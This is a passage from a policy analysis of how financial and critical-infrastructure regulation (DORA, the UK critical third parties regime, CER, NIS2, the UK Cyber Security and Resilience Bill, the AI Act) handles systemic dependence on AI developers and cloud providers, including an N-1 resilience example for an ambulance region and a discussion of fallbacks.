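A trading halt would interrupt the cycle in which each agent's sales lower prices and prompt other agents to sell. It would also give people time to find out whether prices were falling because of real news or because of a fault. But investors who needed cash could not sell, and traders who expected a halt might rush to sell beforehand. If trading resumed with the same agents and instructions, the selling could start again, so firms would have to correct or disconnect their agents during the halt.

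A narrower rule could stop only the AI agents and let people continue trading. This might work while agents handle a small part of the market, but if they did most of the buying, switching them off could make prices fall further. Regulators would also need to know which orders came from AI agents, including orders that a person had approved without much thought.

Markets can close for an hour because they already close overnight and most trades can wait, but emergency departments can't stop accepting patients while a developer looks for a fault.

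## Designating critical providers: the financial-sector model

If a service can't safely stop, regulators can at least try to make the companies behind it more dependable. In finance they do this by designating critical third parties and supervising them directly. A company that rents out computers can come under financial supervision because enough banks rent from it, even if it holds no one's money and has done nothing wrong.

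The financial sector's rules on critical providers come closer than any other current law to regulating dependence itself. The EU has designated 19 providers and the UK nine, but neither list includes a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

### How the EU chooses providers

The process under DORA starts with a register that each financial firm must keep of all its contracts for ICT services. According to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, the register must distinguish contracts that support a "critical or important" function from the rest. The firm must report new contracts to its supervisor at least once a year and provide the full register on request. Before signing a contract for a critical function, the firm must consider whether the provider would be hard to replace, whether the firm already relies on that provider or a closely connected one, and whether a long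 chain of subcontractors would make the service hard to monitor.

Each register shows one firm's suppliers, so supervisors have to combine many registers to see what the sector depends on. The EU's three European Supervisory Authorities do this for banking, for insurance and pensions, and for securities markets. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes the first round of designations. The authorities collected the registers, worked with national supervisors to assess each provider, notified the candidates for designation, and heard their objections.

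A provider must meet all four of DORA's criteria to be designated as critical, as Reed Smith's *DORA designation and oversight of critical third party service providers* points out. The table separates what supervisors can count from what they have to judge.

| Criterion | What supervisors can count | What they have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Impact of a large failure | Financial firms served, and the value of their assets | How badly financial services would suffer |
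| Importance of the customers | Systemically important institutions that rely on the provider | How far other firms depend on those institutions |
| Reliance for critical or important functions | Firms that use the provider for such functions | Whether functions ultimately depend on it through subcontractors |
| Substitutability | Market share, number of rivals, cost and time of moving | Technical complexity, and the risks of moving |

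Designation therefore depends on more than size. A company that sold meeting-room software to every bank in Europe would probably not be designated, because the banks could manage without it. A much smaller company that processed payments for the ten largest banks might be.

Supervisors can also count a firm's reliance on a provider through subcontractors, which carries as much weight as a direct contract. In practice, they can count only the reliance that firms know about. According to DORA's preamble, many contracts do not let firms fully monitor subcontracting.

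According to Advisera's *Article 31*, a provider has six weeks to respond after it receives notice of the assessment. If the authorities designate the provider, oversight begins no later than a month after they notify it, and it must tell its financial customers about the designation. The authorities update the list of designated providers every year. A provider not on the list can apply to join, and the authorities must decide within six months.

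The authority whose firms hold the most assets among the provider's customers, out of the three, then becomes the provider's lead overseer. If the banks that used a cloud provider had €20 trillion in assets and the insurers had €8 trillion, the European Banking Authority would take the role. The provider pays for its own supervision under a fees regulation listed by the law firm Elvinger Hoss (2024).

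### What the lead overseer can do

The lead overseer assesses whether the provider properly manages the risks it poses to financial firms. The assessment covers security, continuity of service, the physical protection of data centres, testing, incident reporting and customers' ability to move their data elsewhere. The overseer draws up an annual plan for each provider and can demand documents, open investigations and carry out inspections.

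The overseer can also make recommendations about how a provider rolls out software updates, which is what went wrong at CrowdStrike, or about contract terms that could create a single point of failure. It can recommend that a provider not hire a particular subcontractor outside the EU if the work concerns critical functions and the arrangement clearly and seriously threatens financial stability or financial firms.

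A provider that refuses to cooperate can face a daily penalty of up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months, according to Advisera's *Article 35*. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion a year, that is about €2.7 million a day and €500 million in total, or half a per cent of annual turnover. The AI Act's maximum fine for the developer of a general-purpose model is 3 per cent of annual turnover, six times as much.

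The payments apply only when a provider withholds information, obstructs an investigation or fails to report what it has done about a recommendation. A provider that openly rejects a recommendation pays nothing, but it should explain why. If the explanation is missing or inadequate, the overseer should publish a notice of non-compliance.

After that, as a last resort, national authorities can order the provider's financial-sector customers to suspend some or all use of the service until the provider deals with the risk, according to Advisera's *Article 42*. This raises the same difficulty as withdrawing the triage model. Ordering every bank to leave a large cloud provider would cause the disruption that designation is meant to prevent, and the provider knows this. A partial order is a more believable threat because the authorities could, for example, stop banks from deploying one faulty service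 while letting them keep using the others.

### Designation in the UK

The UK's finance ministry, the Treasury, designates a provider as a critical third party if disruption to its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. According to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Treasury generally acts on a recommendation from the regulators, but it can designate a provider without one and can remove a provider from the list. The Bank of England, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers) then oversee the provider jointly.

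The regulators concentrate on the services that matter to the financial system, so most of a large technology company's business concerns them little. For those services, the provider must manage risks effectively and communicate promptly with regulators and customers, especially during major incidents. The regulators' 2024 rules also require it to test how it would cope with severe but plausible disruption and to submit a self-assessment every year. When a serious incident occurs, it must send the regulators and affected firms an initial report, updates and a final report.

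Incident reporting may be the most useful of these duties. During an outage at a shared supplier, forty banks may each waste an hour looking for a fault in their own systems before realising that the problem is at the supplier. A prompt notice would save them that hour, and regulators would know that the forty complaints have one cause.

These duties are binding, whereas the EU overseer has to rely mostly on recommendations. But the UK took longer to use its powers. Its regime took effect on 1 January 2025, and the first designations followed more than 18 months later.

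### The companies on the lists

The EU published its first list of critical providers on 18 November 2025. It includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as well as data centre operators, telecommunications companies and specialist financial technology firms (TLT, *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*).

The UK designated its first four providers, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, with effect from 13 July 2026. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England said in the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* that such companies "can introduce new forms of systemic risk" as financial institutions come to depend on them.

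In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3. BlackRock, best known as a fund manager, also sells Aladdin, a system for managing investments, to other institutions. Form3 provides payment technology and is far smaller than Amazon. It runs its services on several clouds so that payments can continue if one fails. The law sets no limit on designations, but the government expects the number to stay small (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

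The Treasury Committee had asked for major AI and cloud providers to be on the British list by the end of 2026. By early December, the government had designated major cloud providers but no specialist AI developers.

The EU may act first. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December indicated that such developers would probably meet DORA's criteria in future. Marc Andries, the joint oversight director for DORA, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining the framework. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) likewise says direct oversight could "eventually" happen. The officials gave no timetable.

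A developer that wants to be designated can apply now. If it applied this month, the authorities would have to decide by June 2027. The law firm Simmons & Simmons argues in *DORA* that volunteering can give a provider a competitive edge because it signals a willingness to submit to regulatory scrutiny. That might well appeal to an AI company trying to win cautious banks as customers.

### An undesignated model on a designated cloud

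Some AI models already come under partial oversight because a designated company supplies them. For instance, banks can buy access to Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud, in which case Amazon runs the model on its own computers and the bank's contract is with Amazon. The lead overseer can examine whether that service stays available, how Amazon protects it and what Amazon would do if a data centre failed.

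The overseer has much less influence over the model itself. Anthropic decides how to train Claude, when to release a new version and when to retire an old one. A new version could begin to misread loan applications even while Amazon's service was working perfectly. The overseer could then ask Amazon what it knew and recommend better contract terms, such as longer notice before a version is retired, but it could not send inspectors to Anthropic.

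If the bank instead buys Claude directly from Anthropic, its supplier is an undesignated company, even if the model runs in the same Amazon data centre. The bank may also get Claude inside a software company's product, and then it has no contract with either Anthropic or Amazon. Business Quarter notes that financial institutions have to consider their dependence on model developers in such cases too.

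Google's models are different because Google also runs a designated cloud. DORA requires the authorities to apply the criteria to a corporate group's services as a whole, so they can consider Google's models and cloud together. Two banks could therefore use equally capable models for the same task, but one would depend on a designated group for both model and cloud, and the other only for the cloud. That difference comes from how the companies are organised, not from how much harm a failure would do.

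### Would an AI developer qualify?

Large AI developers probably meet DORA's criteria on the number and importance of their customers. Nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l'IA* reports a European Central Bank (ECB) warning that AI is concentrating the activities of banks and funds among a few American suppliers.

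It is harder to show that financial firms rely on AI developers for critical functions. In a speech covered by The Brussels Times, ECB president Christine Lagarde said that most current uses involve limited autonomy, though agents are starting to take on more discretion in areas such as trading strategies. A firm can depend on AI that has little autonomy, but the authorities would need to identify specific critical functions that could not continue without a developer's model. British firms' growing use of outside suppliers for their most important AI suggests that the authorities could find some.

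A developer could most easily contest the criterion on substitutability. It could argue that a bank can redirect its requests to a rival's model in days, citing Evident's finding that large banks shifted much of their AI use away from OpenAI. But those banks moved when it suited them, and a rival might not be able to take them all on at once after a sudden failure. DORA's criteria also cover the cost and risk of moving, which are higher for a bank that has spent months testing one model on its own loan applications. On balance, the officials' "probably" seems right, although it may be truer of some developers than others.

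Designation would be most useful for faults that do not look like outages. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) calls one such fault silent degradation. In the paper's example, a bank starts lending to a new kind of customer, and its credit model gradually becomes less accurate. The model still answers every request on time, so availability monitoring finds nothing wrong. The same can happen when a developer changes a model that its customers have already tested.

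Each bank sees only its own results and may take months to notice a small decline. The developer knows when it changed the model and receives complaints from many customers, so it is more likely to recognise a common fault. Requiring developers to announce changes in advance and report serious losses of accuracy would therefore give banks information they can't easily get themselves. Regulators would have to adapt incident rules written for cloud providers to define how inaccurate a working model must become before it counts as an incident.

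Shelby also observes that firms tend to assign AI governance and operational resilience to separate teams, which rarely share a register. A bank may have carefully checked a model for fairness but never asked how it would lend money without the model. If this is common, the registers that supervisors use to choose critical providers will understate how much banks depend on AI developers.

Designation has practical drawbacks in a market that changes quickly. Supervisors work from yearly registers, and a developer that looks essential in one year's data could have lost many of its customers by the time inspectors arrive. Oversight also costs money, and large developers can afford it more easily than small ones. The authorities could reduce both problems by starting with the two or three developers whose importance is hardest to dispute.

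### The United States and the Financial Stability Board

The United States has no comparable list of critical technology providers. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, federal bank regulators can examine a company that performs certain services for a bank much as if the bank were doing the work itself. They do not first have to show that the whole sector relies on the company, so in principle they could reach an AI developer sooner than their European counterparts could. But the power covers only services for banks, so it does not extend to a model that only insurers and fund managers use. The Act also does not require anyone to add up how much the financial system depends on one supplier.

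At the international level, the Financial Stability Board published a draft set of 12 non-binding "sound practices" for adopting AI in June 2026. It has yet to publish the final version. *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, by Freas, Werry and Simon, summarises the draft for financial institutions. Under the practices, firms should have a board-approved AI strategy, keep an inventory of AI systems, rank uses by risk and define when a person must review a decision. Before relying on outside suppliers, they should check them thoroughly, plan how they would leave and consider concentration risk.

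This advice is for individual firms, so it doesn't measure the sector's total dependence. Freas and colleagues still expect the practices to influence supervisors, and better inventories would at least make the registers more accurate.

The draft's case studies also support direct oversight of developers. Banks described "information gaps", such as not knowing what data a supplier had trained its model on or how the supplier used the bank's own data. Some of these banks are very large customers, and if they can't get answers by negotiating, an overseer with a legal right to documents might do better.

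A list of suppliers would miss AI systems that firms build themselves. One large international bank, for example, built its own AI system to detect fraud, which monitors more than 80 million signals a day and now drives 75 per cent of the bank's card fraud rules. The bank has come to depend heavily on AI for an important function, but designation would affect this system only through whatever outside models or computing it uses.

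### Oversight of foreign companies

Most of the largest providers are American, which limits what European authorities can do. Under DORA, financial firms may use a designated provider from outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of designation. The subsidiary gives the overseer staff to question and an office to inspect, but it might not control the engineers who run the service. When Amazon's database failed in Virginia in October 2025, a European subsidiary could perhaps have explained the fault to regulators, but it probably could not have repaired it.

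Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report similar doubts in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, noting that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries. DORA allows inspections outside the EU, but only if the provider consents and the local authority does not object. The penalty may also be smaller than it looks, because it depends on the turnover of "the critical ICT third-party service provider", and a company might argue that this means only the designated subsidiary, not its parent.

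For cloud computing, the British Treasury designated regional subsidiaries such as Microsoft Ireland Operations. For investment systems and data, it designated two American companies directly, BlackRock Financial Management, Inc. and Bloomberg L.P. Designating the company that runs the service makes it clearer who is accountable, though a British regulator still can't easily enforce an order in New York.

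For AI developers the problem could be worse, because the most important decisions concern one model that customers around the world share. An overseer in Paris can ask for a local data centre, but requiring a local version of every model would sacrifice much of the benefit. But a correction made for European banks would usually reach everyone else. In January 2026, the EU authorities and the British regulators signed an agreement to cooperate on oversight. Cooperation with American authorities would help more, since they are much closer to the people who build the models.

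### Does designation imply a rescue?

When lenders expect a government to rescue a bank, they charge it less interest, and the bank has less reason to be careful. Designation could have a similar effect on a technology company, because it is an official finding that the company's failure would endanger the financial system. If lenders expected a rescue and charged a designated AI developer half a percentage point less interest on €20 billion of debt, the developer would save €100 million a year. A smaller rival without the designation would pay the full rate, so a policy meant to deal with concentration would help the largest developer stay ahead.

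Neither regime promises public money. The FCA stresses that designation is not authorisation and that oversight covers only the resilience of services to UK financial firms. Investors also knew that Amazon's cloud was important long before any regulator designated it, so they probably learned little from the designation. They might learn more from the designation of a younger AI company that needs to keep raising money and whose importance to banks is not public. Hardly any evidence exists yet, because the oldest designations are barely a year old. Researchers could check whether designated companies' borrowing costs fell compared with those of similar companies.

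More seriously, designation may create an expectation of rescue without the safeguards that bank supervisors impose in return. Banks must hold capital against losses, and large ones must plan for their own orderly failure. The lead overseer's assessment under DORA covers security, governance and continuity plans but includes no minimum capital requirement, so a developer could pass every inspection and still run out of money.

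If that happened, a government would need to save the service, but not the company's investors. It could let them lose everything while an administrator kept the model running for, say, six months and charged customers for it. DORA already requires contracts for critical functions to include a transition period in which the provider continues the service, and it requires all ICT contracts to cover access to data if the provider becomes insolvent. These terms help, but a bankrupt developer can't continue the service if it can't pay its cloud provider. An overseer could ask developers to set aside enough money for the transition, or to arrange in advance for the cloud provider to keep the model running.

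### Do customers check less?

A bank that knows regulators are inspecting its cloud provider may feel less need to do its own checks. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) asked whether the EU list would relieve financial firms of some of their regulatory burden, particularly the contract terms that DORA requires. Formally it does not, because both regimes leave firms fully responsible for managing their suppliers. DORA's preamble also rules out treating regulators' oversight as a substitute for the firms' own.

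Some reduction in checking would be sensible. If 500 banks each send the same provider a long questionnaire, they mostly get the same answers, and the provider's security staff spend their time responding. One team of inspectors with legal powers could learn more at lower cost.

Banks may also neglect safeguards of their own that the provider's overseer cannot check. For example, a bank may never have switched on the excellent backups its cloud provider offers, or it may have nobody left who can process payments by hand. To guard against this, supervisors could let banks rely on the overseer's findings about the provider but test more strictly whether the banks could cope without the provider.

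Customers may also mistake designation for a mark of quality. A company gets onto the list because many firms depend on it, which is little evidence of how well it runs its systems. Simmons & Simmons's advice about a competitive edge makes sense only if some customers make that mistake.

### More dependable providers, more dependent customers

If customers do treat it that way, designation could increase the dependence it was supposed to make safer. Suppose 60 of 100 banks use a provider that is down for one day a year. Oversight halves its downtime, and the improvement attracts another 30 banks. The total disruption falls from 60 bank-days a year to 45. But if harm grows with the square of the number of banks that fail together, the harm rises from 3,600 units to 4,050. The provider would have to cut its downtime by 56 per cent, not 50, to leave the harm unchanged.

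Nobody knows whether designation attracts customers on anything like this scale. Supervisors are well placed to find out, because the registers show which firms use each provider for critical functions. They could compare designated providers with similar ones that narrowly missed designation. If the designated providers gained customers faster, the authorities would have reason to consider more than resilience.

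DORA gives them few ways to act on such a finding. Its preamble rejects rigid caps on firms' exposure to providers "at this stage" and calls for the lead overseer to look for dangerous concentration and maintain a dialogue with the companies concerned. The overseer can recommend changes that would make a failure less widespread, such as separating a cloud's regions more completely, without asking any customer to leave. It might recommend that an AI developer release updates to a tenth of the banks at a time, so that a faulty version doesn't reach all of them on the same day, but it could do little about a flaw present in the model from the start.

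A hospital that uses the same cloud provider as banks gets some benefit from this oversight. The lead overseer must also minimise the risk of disrupting customers outside finance. But the hospital's dependence does not count towards designation, so a developer whose model ran triage in every emergency department in Europe would not qualify if it had no financial customers. The EU's legislators did not intend DORA to fill that gap. They wrote in its preamble that direct oversight of providers seemed suitable only for digital resilience in finance, and that it should not become a model for supervising even other areas of financial services.

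## Resilience rules for critical infrastructure outside finance

For power, water, health and transport, lawmakers usually start from the service that has to keep running and work back to what it needs. An ambulance service needs crews, vehicles, fuel, telephones and electricity. If its call handlers use AI to decide which patients get help first, it also needs the model and the cloud service that runs it. Financial regulators supervise some suppliers directly, but in these sectors lawmakers mostly place duties on the organisation that provides the service and expect it to manage its own supply chain.

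### The Critical Entities Resilience Directive

The broadest law of this kind is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2557* (2022), usually called the Critical Entities Resilience (CER) Directive. It replaced a 2008 directive that covered only energy and transport and focused on protecting individual assets. A 2019 evaluation found that protecting individual assets could not prevent every disruption, because infrastructure had become so interconnected. The CER Directive covers eleven sectors, including health, drinking water and food distribution, and addresses every kind of hazard, from floods to sabotage.

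Each member state assesses the risks to its essential services, including how far sectors depend on one another, and then identifies its critical entities. *Article 6 Identification of critical entities* (Springlex, 2022) defines these as organisations that provide an essential service, have critical infrastructure in the country and would cause significant disruption if an incident hit them. To judge the disruption, authorities consider how many people use the service, how far other sectors depend on it, the organisation's market share and whether alternatives exist. Much the same factors determine cumulative reliance on AI, but authorities assess them for a hospital or a power company, not for an AI model that both might use.

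Member states had until 17 July 2026 to identify their critical entities (DLA Piper, *CER Directive enters a new phase as "critical entity" designation deadline arrives*, 2026). Once notified, an organisation has nine months to assess its risks, including its dependence on other sectors, and ten months to take measures such as finding alternative supply chains. If the notice came in mid-August 2026, the first assessment is due by mid-May 2027. Authorities that want to know how much critical services depend on AI could ask about it in this round of assessments.

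The directive leaves cybersecurity to a companion law. It also exempts digital infrastructure companies, such as cloud providers, from most of its duties, though member states still have to identify the critical ones. Organisations that provide the same essential service in six or more member states can receive advisory missions, which check the measures they have taken. An AI developer would not qualify simply by having customers in all 27 member states, because developing models is not one of the sectors the directive covers.

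### NIS2 and its supply-chain assessments

The companion law, the NIS2 Directive, applies to far more organisations, covering medium-sized and large ones (roughly, those with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in annual turnover) in 18 sectors. They must manage the risks to their computer systems, keep backups, plan for recovery and warn the authorities of a significant incident within 24 hours. These duties apply to accidents as well as attacks, so a hospital whose AI triage went offline because of a data-centre fault might have to report the outage.

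NIS2 also requires each organisation to consider the security of its direct suppliers, which for the hospital include the company that sells the triage software. That company would have to check the model developer only if NIS2 covered the company too. A firm with 30 employees is probably too small to be covered, so the hospital's dependence on the model may go unexamined. It is also unclear whether NIS2 covers the developer itself, because the directive lists cloud providers and data centres but not AI developers. A model that customers reach through an API might count as a cloud service, but a developer could dispute that.

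Article 22 is the provision closest to cumulative reliance. It lets EU and national authorities jointly assess the supply chain of a critical digital product or service. Under the directive's preamble, the authorities should choose what to assess based on how much essential organisations rely on the product or service, whether they use it for critical functions, whether alternatives exist and, for emerging technologies, how significant it may become. General-purpose AI models seem an obvious candidate for assessment.

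These assessments follow the example of a 2019 study of 5G mobile networks. That study led to recommendations, published in 2020, that each network operator avoid depending heavily on one equipment supplier and that governments ensure a balance of suppliers across the country. The recommendation to governments was unusual in this field because it concerned a national total, but it was not binding, and many countries were slow to act on it. A balance of AI suppliers would be harder to check, because different suppliers may use the same model.

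### The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Britain's Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 give regulators no power over most of the suppliers on which essential services rely. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would change this. Shelby (2026), in *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, calls it the most significant reform of British cybersecurity law in nearly a decade. The Bill was still not law in early December 2026. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to return to the Bill on 7 December. Slaughter and May, in *NCSC insights into what the CSRB means for the UK’s critical suppliers*, expects final approval in early 2027 and compliance deadlines probably in 2028.

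The Bill would let regulators designate a supplier as critical if it meets the conditions set out in the UK government's *Designating critical suppliers*. The supplier must sell directly to an organisation that the regulator oversees and rely on computer systems to do so. It must also be the case that an incident affecting those systems could disrupt essential or digital services, and that the disruption would be likely to have a significant impact on the economy or daily life. The regulator must consider whether customers could realistically buy elsewhere and whether other rules already deal with the risk. Ministers will define the supplier's duties later, in secondary legislation.

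The government's main example is Synnovis, which runs pathology tests for London hospitals. A cyber-attack on the company in June 2024 disrupted more than 11,000 appointments and operations and led to an urgent call for blood donors. The attack affected several hospitals at once, much as the failure of a shared triage model could.

An AI developer might qualify as a critical supplier too. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the Bill could cover the developer of any model that an energy company uses, including an open-weight one. This seems right if the energy company buys access from the developer. If the model is part of another firm's software, the developer supplies that firm instead, and a regulator could designate the developer only if that firm were itself a regulated digital or managed service provider. It is also doubtful that a developer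 "supplies" an open-weight model that somebody just downloads.

In August 2026, the government proposed amendments to the Bill that would let a senior minister order companies in critical sectors to disable or remove a vendor's products on national security grounds, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*. If many services depended on that vendor's model, the order itself would cause an outage. An amendment from 19 October mostly addresses model risk. It would help the government find out how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

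One of the Bill's thresholds does depend on a total. The Bill would cover companies that manage the flow of electricity to smart appliances if they control at least 300 megawatts altogether, according to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. A home car charger uses about 7 kilowatts, so a company would reach the threshold with roughly 43,000 of them. A fault that switched them all on at once could affect the grid, although no single charger would. A similar rule for AI might cover any company whose model handles more than a set number of emergency calls a day, even if each of its customers is small.

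MPs considered a stricter rule in February 2026, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting)* (2026). An amendment would have limited how many customers in a sector one managed service provider (a company that runs other organisations' IT) could serve, so that its failure would not significantly disrupt the country. The opposition spokesman objected that this could restrict customers' choice and their access to scarce expertise. The committee did not adopt the amendment.

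MPs in the same debate raised a problem that the Bill only partly solves. One pointed out that power, transport and water companies often use identical control equipment from very few manufacturers, so a single flaw could disrupt several sectors even if every operator had met its duties. Another doubted that regulators could tell which suppliers were critical, since a hospital also stops working without its cleaners, porters and taxis. A colleague suggested they consider how time-sensitive each service is. That would help with AI, because a hospital may need triage within minutes but could wait a week for software that drafts discharge letters.

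### Australia's register of critical assets

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 gives the government more information about dependence. Operators provide information for a confidential register of critical assets, and many must have a programme for managing risks, including supply-chain risks. The responsible minister can declare an asset a "system of national significance", taking into account its links with other critical assets. The government can then require the operator to hold cybersecurity exercises and look for weaknesses in its systems.

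An Australian operator must also notify any outside company that stores or processes the operator's business-critical data. An AI provider could learn this way that a water company depends on it, which the EU directives do not ensure. But the duty covers only one step of the supply chain, and the Act does not require anyone to count how many assets depend on the same model.

### AI as a safety component

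The EU's AI Act covers infrastructure more directly, classing AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The Digital Omnibus moved the start of these rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI that is a safety component of a product under EU safety law, such as a lift, it moved the date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Operators can generally keep using systems installed before the rules start without complying, unless the design changes significantly, so a grid company that installs AI in 2027 may not have to comply for years.

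The preamble to the 2024 Act describes "safety components" narrowly, as components that protect infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. An AI system that balanced supply and demand on the grid might fall outside the category because the grid could not run without it. The Act's formal definition is wider and includes components whose failure endangers health or property, so a court might decide that such a system is covered.

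Even if the definition is read generously, the rules cover each system separately, as they do for triage software. The supplier must manage the system's risks, test its accuracy and allow for human oversight, but nobody has to work out what would happen if forty water companies lost the same system on the same day. The Act's duty to report serious incidents doesn't require this either. For infrastructure, it applies to disruption that is "serious and irreversible", and a company could argue that a nine-hour outage was reversible. The company would still have to report an outage that caused a death or serious harm to someone's health.

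### The N-1 rule

Electricity grids have a rule that applies to the whole system. Under the N-1 rule, a grid with N components must keep working within its limits after losing any one of them. Suppose that three lines, each able to carry 1,000 megawatts, supply a city that uses 2,400. Each line carries 800 megawatts, so an inspector who checked the lines one at a time would find nothing wrong. But if one failed, the other two would have to carry 1,200 each and would overload. The operator must therefore reduce the total flow on the lines to 2,000 megawatts and get the other 400 from elsewhere.

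Grid operators keep a list of possible failures, and their software repeatedly calculates the effect of each. After a real failure, they must restore the safety margin quickly, because the next one could bring down the system. In September 2003, a Swiss power line failed, and operators had not yet taken enough load off the remaining lines when a second one failed 24 minutes later. Nearly all of Italy soon lost power.

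European grid rules also require operators to assess whether to plan for "exceptional contingencies", in which several components fail together from one cause, such as the collapse of a pylon that carries two lines. This part of the rules is the most useful for AI, because products that look separate may share a model.

### An ambulance region with one model

Suppose that an ambulance region has 20 call handlers and receives 120 emergency calls an hour at its busiest. Each handler can deal with eight calls an hour with an AI triage product and four without it, so the region can take 160 calls an hour with the product and 80 without. The region fails an N-1 test because, if the product failed at the busiest time, the queue would grow by 40 callers an hour and reach 120 after three hours.

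The region then buys a second product from another company, and ten handlers use each product. If one product fails, ten handlers still take 80 calls an hour and the other ten take 40, for a total of 120, which is just enough. But if both products use the same model and that model fails, the region can again take only 80 calls an hour.

| Arrangement | Calls per hour if one product fails | Calls per hour if one model fails | Result at 120 calls per hour |
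|---|---|---|---|
| One product | 80 | 80 | Fails |
| Two products, same model | 120 | 80 | Passes for products, fails for models |
| Two products, different models | 120 | 120 | Passes for both |

The region could pass the test by buying a different model, hiring ten more handlers, or training the existing ones to take six calls an hour without AI. The rule would leave that choice to the region, just as grid operators can choose between building a line and changing where power comes from.

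### What would count as a component

The answer in the ambulance example depends on what counts as a component. A list of possible failures would have to include each product, model and cloud region, and perhaps the service that staff use to log in. Hacker and colleagues distinguish failures of one widely used model from failures of several models with similar training data or designs. An N-1 test could cover the first fairly easily. For the second, a regulator would have to decide whether two models are similar enough to treat like two power lines on one pylon, and the evidence on correlated errors doesn't yet give a clear threshold.

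The test would also have to specify how quickly the service must recover. A grid has to withstand a failure immediately, but an ambulance service might manage with a queue for five minutes, and a water company could send its bills a week late.

N-1 planning, which tests on paper whether a service can cope with losing any one component, doesn't cover an AI model that keeps running but gives bad advice. An ambulance region would need some way to detect the fault before its N-1 plan could help, such as regularly having experienced staff judge a sample of calls without seeing the AI's answer.

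### Who could run the test

A grid operator can apply the N-1 rule because it has a detailed model of its network and the authority to change how power flows. Nobody has both for AI. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use the models, while users know how they will use them but may be unaware of the weaknesses.

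An ambulance region could run part of the test itself by measuring how many calls its staff can take without AI. It would also need its software suppliers to disclose which models and clouds they use. It could then do the calculation in a spreadsheet, but would have to repeat it whenever a supplier changed models.

Testing each region separately could still give a misleading answer. Suppose ten regions like the first one each plan to send excess calls to a neighbour. A region that loses its AI has 40 excess calls an hour, and a neighbour with working AI has room for exactly 40 more. Each plan works if only one region loses its AI, but if all ten use the same model and it fails, they have 400 excess calls an hour and none has room for them. A national health authority would have to test all ten together. Grid operators do something similar when they coordinate their calculations across borders.

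### Totals across sectors

Existing law lets authorities ask about AI in considerable detail. The CER Directive and NIS2 don't have to mention AI for a hospital's continuity plan to cover it, and a regulator could reject a plan that left out an obvious dependence on a model. But neither directive creates an equivalent of the contract registers that financial supervisors use.

Suppose one model supports 15 per cent each of a country's emergency call handling, water treatment and rail maintenance planning. The health, water and transport regulators might each reasonably conclude that the developer was a modest supplier. If the model failed, it would disrupt all three services at once, and the effects would be much worse than any of the regulators expected, particularly if the water companies' emergency plans relied on engineers travelling by train.

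The British Bill partly addresses this. Its test for critical suppliers refers to disruption of essential services "generally", among everyone the supplier serves, so a regulator could apparently count effects outside its own sector. Regulators must also share information with one another when considering a designation. But somebody first has to suspect that a supplier matters, and the Bill gives no regulator the task of looking for models used in several sectors. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that in June 2026 MPs voted 255 to 77 against requiring a strategy on the risks of foreign interference and reliance on foreign technology. Such a strategy would at least have given the government a reason to look across sectors.

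In the EU, the national risk assessments under the Critical Entities Resilience (CER) Directive are the natural place to assess total dependence on AI, because they must already cover how sectors depend on one another. Member states had to complete the first assessments by January 2026 and must repeat them at least every four years. A government that left AI out of its first assessment could therefore wait until January 2030 to include it.

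## Fallbacks: keeping critical functions going without AI

A government that finds heavy reliance on one model can ask for fallbacks before it asks anyone to use less AI. Fallbacks are ways of keeping functions going when the AI is unavailable or untrusted. One option for the ambulance region that failed the N-1 test was to train call handlers to take six calls an hour without AI, up from four. That would help only if the handlers could still do it years later, after AI had made most of their decisions.

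### Another AI, simpler automation or people

The closest substitute for a failed AI system is another AI system, which can start within seconds and take the full load. But it is useless if it shares the fault, as it might if both models run in the same cloud region or have the same blind spots. An organisation's contracts and data also affect how easily it can move to a rival provider.

Simpler automation means software that follows fixed rules. A bank that loses its AI fraud detector could hold every transfer above €5,000 to a new recipient. This would miss some fraud and annoy many honest customers, but the rule doesn't depend on training data or a distant supplier, so it is unlikely to fail for the same reason as the AI. Shelby gives the example of a bank that replaces its rules for monitoring payments with a machine-learning model. To be able to fall back on the old rules, the bank has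 to keep them and update them as criminals change their methods.

People are the most flexible fallback and usually the slowest. They can handle cases that no rule covers, but they retire, change jobs and forget.

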